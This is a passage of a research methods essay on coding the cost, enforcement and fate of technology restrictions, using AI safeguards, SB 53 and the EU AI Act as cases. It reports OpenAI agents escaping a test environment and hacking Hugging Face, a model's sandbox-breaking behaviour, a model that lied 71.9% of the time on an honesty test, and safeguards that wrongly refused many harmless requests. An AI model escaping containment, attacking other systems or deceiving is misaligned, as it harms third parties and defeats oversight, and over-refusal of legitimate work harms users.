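The obvious place to start is an official impact assessment, which US agencies must prepare for any rule they expect to cost more than $100 million a year. These assessments routinely count equipment and running costs, but Harrington and colleagues list disrupted production, discouraged investment and slower innovation among the omissions. Those omissions matter a great deal for a ban, because what people lose is mainly the use of the banned technology. According to *Three Myths about Federal Regulation*, published US rules rarely include quantitative estimates of costs or benefits, so most rules have no usable figure.

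Prices are harder to skew to suit an argument. American power plants can trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide, and the price of a permit shows roughly what it costs to remove one more ton. Industry had predicted costs of up to $1,500 a ton, but permits sold for about $75 in 1997 and about $150 by early 1999. For a rule that forbids building, the fall in the land's market value measures the cost. But a price measures the cost of the last unit, which may be far from the average, and it also changes for reasons unrelated to the restriction. For example, railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal cheaper to use, which would have cut emissions even without permits.

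Company accounts show lost revenue, which overstates the company's loss. A firm that can no longer sell $100 million of a product that cost $80 million to make has lost $20 million, and less if its customers buy something else from it. The accounts also omit the customers' losses.

A request for a waiver is good evidence that the party making it wanted to do the restricted thing. Anthropic, for example, sells one AI model under two names. Claude Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing security or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos, which has lighter ones. The number of applications would indicate how many organisations find Fable's safeguards costly, though it would miss those that didn't apply because they expected a refusal or found the form too much trouble. The coder should count all requests, whether or not the enforcer granted them.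 A granted waiver is a kind of weakening, so if grants counted as evidence of cost, "costly" restrictions would weaken more often by definition.

Lobbying is the weakest evidence of how large a cost is. The American Prospect describes a fight over new rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which put the cost at $6 billion to $8 billion. One White House economic adviser's staff estimated $60 billion, and industry opponents seized on that figure. What a company spends on lobbying is better evidence than what it claims, but spending also depends on its chance of winning. Lobbying is also a form of usefulness pressure, so a study that uses it to score cost can't test whether cost leads to pressure. Lobbying is better used for the entry test of whether anyone wanted the technology.

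### Predicted and actual costs

The best-known check on official estimates is Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), the published version of the 1999 paper. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* compared predicted with actual costs for 28 rules. Agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated only three. Their estimates of cost per unit, such as per ton of pollution removed, were much less biased. For rules from the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), unit estimates were often accurate, and the errors were about as likely to be too low as too high. However, agencies consistently overestimated the unit costs of rules that work through prices, such as tradable permits.

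The agencies' estimates of total cost were too high largely because the rules had less effect than expected. Sometimes there was less pollution to remove, and sometimes firms did not obey. Industry spent far less than OSHA had predicted on its 1976 standard for coke ovens, mainly because compliance was incomplete. A coder who looked only at spending would record this rule as cheap, although it was demanding and many firms did not fully meet it. The codebook should therefore define cost as what full compliance would cost. Otherwise coders will record weak enforcement as low cost, and the conditional version of the claim will be untestable because it depends on distinguishing the two.

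The same estimate can also be too high, too low or correct, depending on how cost is measured. In an example from the 1999 working paper, an agency expects 100 plants to cut their emissions from 100 units a day to 25, at $200,000 a plant. There are actually 200 plants, which cut emissions from 50 units a day to 25 at $100,000 each. The agency overestimated the cost per plant by a factor of two, underestimated the cost per unit of pollution cut by a third, and got the total of $20 million exactly right.

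People also find unforeseen ways to reduce the losses a restriction causes. In 1986 there was no commercial process for making HFC-134a, but within a few years most new American cars used it as their refrigerant instead of a CFC. When US regulators were setting a limit on hexachlorobenzene in cattle, one estimate was that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but the farmers adapted and destroyed only three.

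A later review, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), gives less support for a general rule about bias. It examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in ways that differed substantially from the EPA's predictions. Only a few of the studies provided any evidence on total cost, and power plants dominate this research because they report detailed data. Fraas and colleagues call the older evidence of overestimation largely suggestive. It is therefore safer for a coder to record who made each estimate and when, and to rely on later evidence for later years, than to halve every official figure.

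### What AI safeguards cost

AI developers can run the same system with and without a restriction, which is impossible for most older technologies. Anthropic's safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that check conversations for dangerous content, such as help with biological weapons, and block it. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The second added about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

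Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the overhead and refusals of the first generation of classifiers "limited the deployment viability" of the system. They work at Anthropic, the company affected, so this is a first-hand account of usefulness pressure. Anthropic responded by reducing both while keeping the safeguard. People who expect every restriction that reduces usefulness to be dropped tend to leave out this outcome.

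An average can hide a large loss for a few users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first generation of classifiers wrongly blocked 1.50% of questions on an easier chemistry exam and 26.05% on a graduate-level one. Coders should record the average loss and, in a separate field, the loss for the worst-hit group, since that group may campaign against the restriction on its own.

Costs do not always fall from one generation to the next. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* acknowledges that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

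The burden then shrank again. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Multiplying the two reductions would be wrong, because the first counts only false positives and the second counts all blocks, which may include correct ones.

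The fall in false positives also had two causes that a coder must separate: the classifier made fewer mistakes, and Anthropic began to let Fable look for software vulnerabilities. Fewer mistakes under the same limit count as a lower cost, but permitting something that used to be forbidden weakens the restriction and belongs in the record of its fate.

Fable and Mythos allow an unusually direct comparison because they are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms. Logan Kelly reports on the blog of the software vendor Waxell that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the blogger paddo (2026), attributes this gap of 5.1 percentage points to Fable's cybersecurity safeguards interfering with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Mythos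 has some safeguards too, so the gap measures only the additional usefulness lost to Fable's safeguards.

The measured loss of usefulness depends heavily on the test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent testing. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and 17.6% of those that its safeguards diverted to an older model, for 22.0% overall, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. If Fable 5 would have done equally well on the diverted tasks, the safeguards lowered its score by 0.8 points, a relative drop of under 4%. But the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest.

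The Chinese developer Moonshot restricted Kimi K3.1 Pro differently, by removing cyberattack material from its training before publishing the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, while a version that kept the material solved 90.5%. The restriction therefore reduced the model's hacking ability by about a tenth. It also put the model behind the open model from DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, which scored 85.7%. The previous Kimi scored only 33.3%, so users who compare the new model with the old one will see a large improvement and may never miss the lost ability.

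The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills. The model scores higher than its predecessor on Moonshot's own coding test, at 61.2% against 55.95%, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. This does not show that cutting its hacking ability left it just as useful to ordinary programmers, because the new model also had much more training. Only the coding score of the version without the cuts could show whether they made it less useful.

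### A five-step scale

Estimates in dollars are usually too rough to rank restrictions. AI Impacts values geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and the nuclear power that some countries forgo at $1 billion to $10 billion plus 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Each of these ranges spans a factor of ten, as does its range for challenge trials. Its separate summary puts the annual cost of nuclear restrictions in some countries at tens of billions of dollars. The estimates become even less certain when they account for who could capture the value. AI Impacts cannot say whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

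The share of value lost is often easier to judge than the amount, because some of the uncertainty cancels out. Whether geoengineering is worth $1 trillion or $10 trillion, a complete halt loses all of it. The share is (*U* − *R*)/*U*, where *U* is the party's net benefit from the unrestricted technology and *R* is the net benefit it can still get under the restriction, including from legal substitutes. If a restriction cuts the time the coding assistant saves from 14 hours a week to ten, the loss is 4/14, or 29%. If a law banned the assistant outright but a legal rival saved 13 hours, the loss would be 1/14, or 7%, so a complete ban can remove less value than a partial limit.

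| Step | Share of value lost | Anchor example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 2% | Anthropic's second-generation classifiers, for a typical user |
| 2 | 2% to under 10% | Fable 5.1's extra safeguards, for a programmer |
| 3 | 10% to under 30% | Anthropic's first-generation classifiers, for a chemist with graduate-level questions |
| 4 | 30% to under 70% | A human-approval rule that halves the trades a system can make |
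| 5 | 70% or more | The US ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, for a firm developing only that vaccine |

Coders compare new cases with the anchors, so the codebook should state the assumptions behind each one. The programmer's 8% loss is 5.1 points out of 60.9, which assumes that value is proportional to the number of tasks completed. To convert computing costs into a loss of usefulness, suppose a request is worth ten cents to a user and uses two cents of computing, for a net benefit of eight cents. A 23.7% overhead then takes away about half a cent, or 6% of the benefit, which puts the first generation at step 2 for a typical user. A 1% overhead takes away about 0.25% of the benefit. The chemist is at step 3 because the classifiers wrongly blocked 26% of such questions, and a blocked question is assumed to be worth nothing.

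If the evidence fits more than one step, the coder should record the range, such as 2 to 4, and the study should calculate results at both ends. A share also doesn't show the size of the total stake. Losing 2% of a trillion-dollar market may create more pressure than losing 90% of a tiny one, so the coder should record the total stake separately, to the nearest power of ten.

### Coding by period

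Each restriction should have one row per year, recording its usefulness cost at the start of that year. A single score for the restriction's whole life would hide the changes that matter most. Suppose a ban sits at step 2 for eight years, rises to step 4 for two, and then lapses. Its average is 2.4, so it would look like a restriction that lapsed while its usefulness cost was fairly low, when in fact it lapsed two years after that cost rose to step 4.

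A restriction's usefulness cost can change even if its text stays the same. Rising electricity demand can raise the usefulness cost of a state's ban on new nuclear plants, and a new substitute can lower that of a ban, as HFC-134a did for car makers. For AI safeguards, a year between rows may be too long. Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so adding a row for each major release would capture more of these changes.

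### Keeping the outcome from the coder

A coder who knows that a legislature repealed a ban will tend to judge the ban costly, because a heavy cost would explain the repeal. This is the main threat to the measurement, since even a slight bias can create the pattern that the study is looking for. Suppose there are 100 costly restrictions and 100 low-cost ones, and 40 in each group lapse, so cost makes no difference. If the coder mistakes ten of the low-cost restrictions that lapsed for costly ones, the lapse rate will be 45% (50 of 110) for restrictions coded as costly and 33% (30 of 90) for those coded as low-cost.

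The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated what is now called hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a description of an obscure event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. He told some of them that one outcome had occurred, varying which one. They rated that outcome as more likely than readers who were told no outcome did, even when it had not occurred. Being told an outcome also changed which facts they thought relevant. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they could not.

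The study therefore has to hide the outcome from the people who score usefulness cost, because telling them to ignore it is not enough. For each restriction and year, one person assembles a packet of documents dated before that year began. For a ban repealed in June 2020, the last packet contains nothing dated after 31 December 2019. Two other people should score the cost from each packet independently, so that the study can report how often they agree. Another person codes what happened to the restriction without seeing the cost scores.

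A coder can still guess the outcome from the size of a packet. A campaign for repeal produces hearings, reports and letters, so a ban in its last year may have many more documents than an uncontested ban. Using the same search and the same maximum number of documents for every restriction reduces this problem, as does shuffling the packets so that the coder never reads one restriction's years in order.

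A language model could score thousands of packets cheaply, but nobody can blind it to a famous case in its training data. Removing the names does not help much, because a description of a refrigerant that damages the ozone layer is enough to identify CFCs. Fischhoff's readers could not follow an instruction to forget what happened next, and the model would be given the same instruction. People know the famous cases too, but a researcher can find someone who has never heard of the strep A ban, whereas the training data of a model trained on much of the web probably includes it.

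Models are safer to use as coders for obscure cases, such as a township's moratorium, and for restrictions whose outcome came after the models' training data ended. A cost score recorded now for a current AI safeguard also cannot reflect a later lapse. For older cases, the researcher can ask each coder, human or model, to score the packet first, then name the restriction and say how it ended. If coders can identify a case, the study should mark it as unblinded and report its results with and without such cases.

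## How is it coded who enforced a restriction?

The conditional version of the claim is that lost usefulness ends restrictions mainly where enforcement is weak. Testing it requires a measure of enforcement, and the usual labels, "voluntary" and "legal", are too coarse. For example, OpenAI's safety promises are voluntary, but in November 2026 California's attorney general sued the company over an incident in July, when its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The attorney general calls the promises deceptive and wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, on the other hand, is legally binding but gives no court the job of enforcing it.

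### Who can punish or repeal

The coder first records who can punish a breach or end the restriction. There are six main kinds of enforcer:

- the restricted party itself, such as an AI company that can withdraw its own promise
- an industry body, which can expel a member or withhold a certificate
- a profession, whose licensing board can stop a doctor from practising
- a funder or insurer, which can withdraw a grant or refuse to cover an activity
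- a local, state or national government, which can fine, prosecute or refuse a permit
- the states that have joined a treaty, which can protest, retaliate or leave

Coding the kind of enforcer captures little about its powers, so a study can also use three scales from *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a paper on international agreements. *Obligation* is how legally binding a rule is, from documents that explicitly disclaim legal force, through duties with escape clauses, to unconditional duties. *Precision* is how clearly the rule specifies what people must do. For example, a speed limit of 50 miles per hour is more precise than a ban on reckless driving. *Delegation* is how much authority outsiders have to interpret and apply the rule. It is lowest where the parties settle disputes by bargaining and highest where courts make binding decisions.

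Abbott and colleagues leave out how strict a rule is and whether anyone obeys it so that researchers can use the scales to test whether legal force improves compliance. As with usefulness cost, coders should score an enforcer's powers without knowing whether the restriction lasted.

Even a precise rule can do little to restrict a company if nobody outside the company can interpret it. In August 2025 the AI developer xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI released a coding model a week later that lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding, and no outside body had the authority to overrule it.

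The three scores should stay separate, because very different rules can have the same total. For example, a binding, precise rule that no court applies would tie with a binding, vague rule that courts interpret. *The Concept of International Delegation* adds that precision can be a sign of low delegation. Legislators who spell out every detail leave less for a court or agency to decide.

### Four more fields

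To study how long restrictions last, the coder also needs to record the penalty for a breach, who can detect a breach, who can end the rule and by what procedure, and any fixed end date. The table shows four contrasting cases. SB 53 is a California law that requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The nuclear column describes a typical state statute.

| | xAI's honesty threshold, August 2025 | SB 53 | State ban on new nuclear plants | 1963 test-ban treaty |
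|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Low | High | High | High |
| Precision | High | Medium | High | High |
| Delegation | Low | High | High | Low |
| Penalty | None fixed | Up to $1 million per violation | Refusal of a permit; court order to stop building | None fixed; other states may resume testing |
| Who can detect a breach | xAI, or outsiders who run the test | Mainly the company and its staff | Almost anyone | Other states, with their own instruments |
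| Who can end it | xAI, by revising its framework | State legislature; Congress, by overriding it | State legislature | Each state for itself, with three months' notice |
| End date | None | None | Usually none | None |

A penalty means little until the coder compares it with what the restricted party would gain from a breach. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. The coder should also record remedies other than fines. The suit against OpenAI seeks only $2,500 per violation, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that it also seeks court orders and the surrender of profits, which could cost far more. No court has yet ruled on the case, and until one does, it would be sensible to mark general consumer law as a possible source of penalties. If coders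 marked it as established, they would have to code nearly every public promise by a company as legally enforced.

Detection matters because an enforcer can't punish a breach that it never hears about. A company can skip a safety test in private much more easily than it could build a nuclear plant in secret. SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, as ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", but the law defines these narrowly, for example as a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. According to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), the state said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold. The Los Angeles Times' *California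 sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office says it still does not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

The exit field should record each step needed to end the rule, including votes, notice periods and any grounds the enforcer must give. The test-ban treaty allows a state to withdraw if "extraordinary events" have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The state itself decides whether such events have occurred, so the condition is less demanding than it sounds. Each state's participation is a separate case, so a withdrawal ends only that state's case.

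If a restriction has an end date, its supporters have to act to keep it, instead of its opponents having to act to repeal it. An evenly split legislature would leave a ban with no end date in place, because repeal needs a majority, but would let a two-year ban expire, because renewal also needs one. The coder should therefore record any end date in the original text, along with any condition that would end the rule, such as the opening of a permanent store for nuclear waste.

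### A law that enforces a company's own text

SB 53 shows why the coding scheme needs separate fields for who can punish a violation and who can repeal the restriction. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, but the company may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

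Suppose a framework forbids the release of any model that passes a certain test of biological knowledge until the company has specified security measures in place. The company risks a penalty if it releases such a model without them, but it can release the same model without breaking its framework if it deletes the clause first and publishes its reasons on time. The law still requires the framework to describe how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and it bars the company from making misleading statements about them. But nobody has to approve changes to the framework, and the law does not set the level of danger at which a safeguard must apply.

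The coder should therefore treat each limit in a framework as its own case, and record that the attorney general can punish a breach and the company can end the limit. The duty to have a framework is a separate case, and the company cannot end that duty. Someone who coded only the statute could report that SB 53 had lasted ten years unchanged, even if every developer had removed the strictest clauses from its framework in the first year.

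### When the enforcer changes, or there are several

According to National Law Review, SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. By then, the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily. When a limit in such a framework becomes legally binding, the coder continues the same case, because the same company is still limiting the same activity. The coder changes only the enforcement fields, from the date the law takes effect. The coder must also check that the law covers the document. Anthropic, for example, keeps its voluntary policy separate from the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53.

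Labeling each restriction by its last enforcer would be a serious mistake. Suppose 100 companies each make a voluntary promise, and each promise has a 20% chance of lapsing each year. After two years 36 have lapsed, and a new law then covers the other 64. If the law has no effect, the promises keep lapsing at 20% a year, and 23 more are gone after another two years.

| Method | Voluntary | Legal |
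|---|---|---|
| Label by last enforcer | 36 of 36 lapsed (100%) | 23 of 64 lapsed (36%) |
| Divide by years under each enforcer | 36 lapses in 180 promise-years (20% a year) | 23 lapses in 115 promise-years (20% a year) |

The first method makes a useless law look highly effective, because the law could cover only promises that had already survived for two years. The second correctly finds no difference. Enforcement can also grow in stages. Abbott and colleagues describe how states adopted a binding but vague convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and added the much more precise Montreal Protocol two years later. A coder who gave the whole period the protocol's scores would overstate the precision of the first two years.

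Some restrictions have several enforcers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so more than one state may be able to punish the same breach. The coder should give each enforcer its own row and record whether any one of them can end the restriction alone or all must agree. If two bodies each have an independent 10% chance of wanting to drop a rule in a given year, the rule has a 19% chance of ending that year if either can end it alone, but a 1% chance if both must agree. Real enforcers are rarely independent, and a single act of Congress could override all the state laws at once.

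### Which rules get strong enforcers?

Even with perfect coding, comparing voluntary rules with legal ones would not show the effect of enforcement, because the two groups may differ in how much they cost to follow. Legislators may pass only the cheaper rules. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier and broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators also weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. A California State Assembly analysis lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and an earlier Assembly analysis describes annual outside audits from 2030, which the final law does not include. If SB 53 lasts for decades, its modest demands may explain that better than its legal force does.

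For example, suppose that 60% of costly rules and 20% of cheap ones lapse within five years, whether or not they are law. There are 100 of each, and legislators enact 80 of the cheap rules but only 20 of the costly ones. Then 28 of the 100 enacted rules lapse (16 cheap and 12 costly), compared with 52 of the 100 voluntary ones (4 cheap and 48 costly). Legal force seems to cut the lapse rate almost in half, even though it has no effect in this example.

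The bias can also run the other way, because governments may reserve strong enforcement for rules that people badly want to break. Suppose legal force halves both lapse rates, to 30% and 10%, but legislators enact 80 of the costly rules and 20 of the cheap ones. Then 26 of the 100 legal rules lapse, against 28 of the voluntary ones. A researcher comparing these totals would see almost no benefit from legal force, even though it halves the lapse rate for both kinds of rule.

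AI governance has a similar problem. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six arrangements for overseeing AI, from court sentencing tools to the voluntary commitments of leading developers. The voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design and covered some of the most capable systems. Rost acknowledges that the sample cannot separate the effects of weak design and capable systems.

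Comparing voluntary and legal rules at the same step of the usefulness-cost scale removes part of the bias, and so does including enforcement as a variable in a regression. Neither method adjusts for unrecorded differences, such as a company's concern for its reputation. Coders can at least record the cost and penalty in each draft of a bill, to show how much its sponsors conceded to get it passed.

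A cutoff in a law can provide a closer comparison. SB 53's duty to follow a published framework applies only to frontier developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A researcher could compare the promises of companies just above that line with those of companies just below it. But there may be only a handful of such companies, and one that expects to cross the line next year may already act as if the law covered it.

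## When does a restriction count as abandoned?

A survival rate depends on what the researcher counts as the end of a restriction. Legislatures repeal some restrictions outright, but they also postpone, weaken and replace them, and a regulator can stop applying a law that has not been repealed. A researcher who judges each case as it comes can arrive at almost any rate, so the codebook has to list the possible outcomes in advance and give a rule for coding each one.

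### Nine fates

| Fate | Decision rule | Lapse? |
|---|---|---|
| In force | The text binds at least as much as on its first day, and the enforcer still acts on breaches | No |
| Weakened | An amendment permits something the old text forbade, or lightens the consequence of a breach | Strict only |
| Suspended or postponed | The enforcer pauses the restriction or delays its start until a stated date or event | Strict only |
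| Expired as planned | The restriction reaches the end date in its original text | No, unless the enforcer rejected a renewal (strict only) |
| Replaced | A new rule on the same activity takes over at once | Strict only, and only if the new rule is looser |
| Obsolete | Nobody can do the restricted thing any more, or nobody wants to | No |
| Struck down | A court voids the restriction | No |
| Withdrawn | The enforcer ends the restriction and puts nothing in its place | Yes |
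| Not applied | The text stands, but the enforcer announces that it will not act, or ignores known breaches for two years | Yes |

The last column uses two definitions of a lapse. Under the strict definition, a restriction lapses once it becomes weaker than it was at the start. Under the lenient one, it lapses only when the enforcer gives it up altogether. A lapse is a defeat by usefulness if the enforcer gave way to people who wanted the technology. Enforcers also drop rules for other reasons, so the study has to establish the cause separately.

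When a one-year moratorium ends on schedule, usefulness pressure may have played no part, because the council chose the length at the start. If the council voted down a proposed extension, the pressure may have mattered, and under the strict definition the lapse counts as abandonment.

A coder can easily call a restriction obsolete too soon. If nobody has applied for a permit in ten years, people may have lost interest in the technology, or they may know they would be refused. The coder should check places without the restriction, and if firms there still build the technology, the restriction is not obsolete.

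When a court strikes down a ban, the legislature that passed it has not abandoned it, even if a company that wants the technology brought the lawsuit. The study therefore stops following the ban on the day of the ruling and does not record a lapse. People who relied on the ban have still lost it, so the study should also publish the share of restrictions that ended for any reason.

The test for weakening should compare a restriction's old and new wording. Measuring weakening by usefulness cost, for example as a drop of one step on the five-step scale, would bias the results. A restriction at step 1 has no step to drop, so restrictions higher on the scale would count as weakened more often by construction. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks and treated a change as material if it altered at least one of six things: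 the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company must disclose, or what follows from a result.

Zhu's codebook also gives rules for recurring cases. Changing "must" to "may" weakens a commitment. Dropping an item from a list narrows the commitment if the list begins with "including", but not if it begins with "for example". If an edit loosens one part of a commitment and tightens another, the coder enters "weakened" and flags it as mixed.

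### Postponed before it began: the EU's high-risk duties

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used for biometric identification, were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date. The correct code is "postponed", which counts as a lapse only under the strict definition.

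Since these duties have never bound anyone, it is not obvious when their lifetime began. It should be measured from the date the legislature adopts the rule, with the first day of application recorded in a separate field. If it were measured from the first day of application, a duty that legislators postponed repeatedly and then repealed would never enter the data, even though it gave way to pressure at an earlier stage than any duty that took effect.

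The new dates also narrowed the duties. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Selling one unit is enough to exempt a whole model. A company that first sells a stand-alone system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling identical copies to private customers without meeting the duties, which would have applied under the old date. The coder should record a weakening as well as a postponement, and the weakening will remain after the duties begin.

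A pause can also depend on an event. The European Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of technical standards. Without a final date, such a link could delay a rule indefinitely, so the codebook needs a limit. For example, coders could change a rule from "postponed" to "withdrawn" after two years without a fixed date.

The same regulation changed other parts of the Act in different ways. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI and now need only take measures to support it, so that duty is weakened. The regulation also took machinery out of the Act's direct reach and required the Commission to write matching requirements into a separate machinery law by August 2028. That duty is being replaced, and no one can tell whether the replacement is looser until the Commission has written it. The regulation's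 ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent is a new case. A coder who treated the AI Act as a single restriction would have to give all of these changes the same outcome.

### Withdrawn after 18 days: the order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer them, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The company responded by cutting off every customer, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. The licence requirement should be coded as the restriction, because Anthropic chose the wider shutdown to make sure it complied.

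Alper, Pitas and colleagues reported for Reuters that the department lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic would begin restoring access the next day. The restriction therefore ended on 30 June, after 18 days, even though the models did not come back until 1 July. A study that checked only which rules were in force each New Year's Day would miss it.

The order could be coded as "withdrawn" or "replaced". The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the department acted after Anthropic had added safeguards, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. A replacement has to limit the same activity. The order limited who could use the models, while the safeguards on the relaunched Fable 5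 limit which questions it will answer. So "withdrawn" is the better code, and the restriction lapsed under both definitions. It may still not have been a defeat by usefulness, because the officials may have got what they wanted.

### In force but widely evaded: Australia's social media ban

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required ten social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 507 teenagers about four months later. Of the 14- and 15-year-olds, 63.8% had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18, who are free to use them. If the younger group would otherwise have matched the older one, the ban had stopped about 27% of the 14- and 15-year-olds who would have used a banned platform (1 − 63.8/87.1). The revised version, *Understanding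 the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026), estimates that the ban had stopped about 25% at that point and only about 5% two months later.

The estimate depends on the comparison group. It would be 35% if the comparison were with American 14- and 15-year-olds, 97.5% of whom use the platforms. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed the same children before the ban and three months after it began. The share of under-16s with an account fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

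None of these figures determines whether the restriction has been abandoned. The law binds platforms and sets no penalty for teenagers, so a 15-year-old who borrows her brother's account has not broken it. The ban is in force because the enforcer has clearly not given up, which is a separate matter from whether platforms comply. In September 2026 Parliament gave the regulator wider powers and raised the penalties (Biometric Update, *Australia expands eSafety powers, doubles penalties in platform accountability push*). In October the communications minister said she expected court action against five platforms (The Straits Times, *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*). By December Meta had blocked more than 1.5 million accounts (Deutschlandfunk, *Social Media-Verbot*, 2026).

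Coders should record evasion in a separate field. Otherwise the study would confuse a rule that people break with a rule that the government has dropped, as Barnett and his co-founders did with Britain's ban on exporting machinery. The fate coded for Australia's social media ban could still change. AP's *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* reports that the High Court has heard two constitutional challenges, one of them from Reddit. If the judges void the law, the code becomes "struck down", however many teenagers were obeying it.

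### The same ten cases under two definitions

The ten restrictions below are invented. Legislatures adopted all of them in the same year, and the researcher looks at them ten years later.

| Case | What happened | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unchanged | survived | survived |
| B | Unchanged | survived | survived |
| C | Unchanged and widely evaded, but the regulator is suing | survived | survived |
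| D | Legislature doubled the permitted size in year 3 | lapsed | survived |
| E | Legislature exempted small firms in year 6 | lapsed | survived |
| F | Government suspended it in year 9, until year 11 | lapsed | survived |
| G | A looser rule replaced it in year 5 | lapsed | survived |
| H | Legislature repealed it in year 4 | lapsed | lapsed |
| I | Regulator stopped applying it in year 7 | lapsed | lapsed |
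| J | Court struck it down in year 10 | left out | left out |

Three of nine restrictions (33%) survived under the strict definition, and seven (78%) survived under the lenient one. Someone who believes that useful technologies overcome restrictions could therefore report that two-thirds gave way within a decade, while an opponent could use the same cases to report that more than three-quarters held. The 44-point gap is the share of restrictions that enforcers loosened or paused without giving them up.

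The choice of definition can also change the result of a test of the graded version of the claim. Suppose a study has 50 costly restrictions and 50 low-cost ones, and legislators repeal ten of each. They also relieve pressure by granting exemptions from another 25 of the costly restrictions, but from only five of the low-cost ones. Under the lenient definition, which counts only repeals, 20% of each group lapsed, so cost seems to make no difference. Under the strict definition, which also counts exemptions, 70% of the costly restrictions lapsed, compared with 30% of the low-cost ones.

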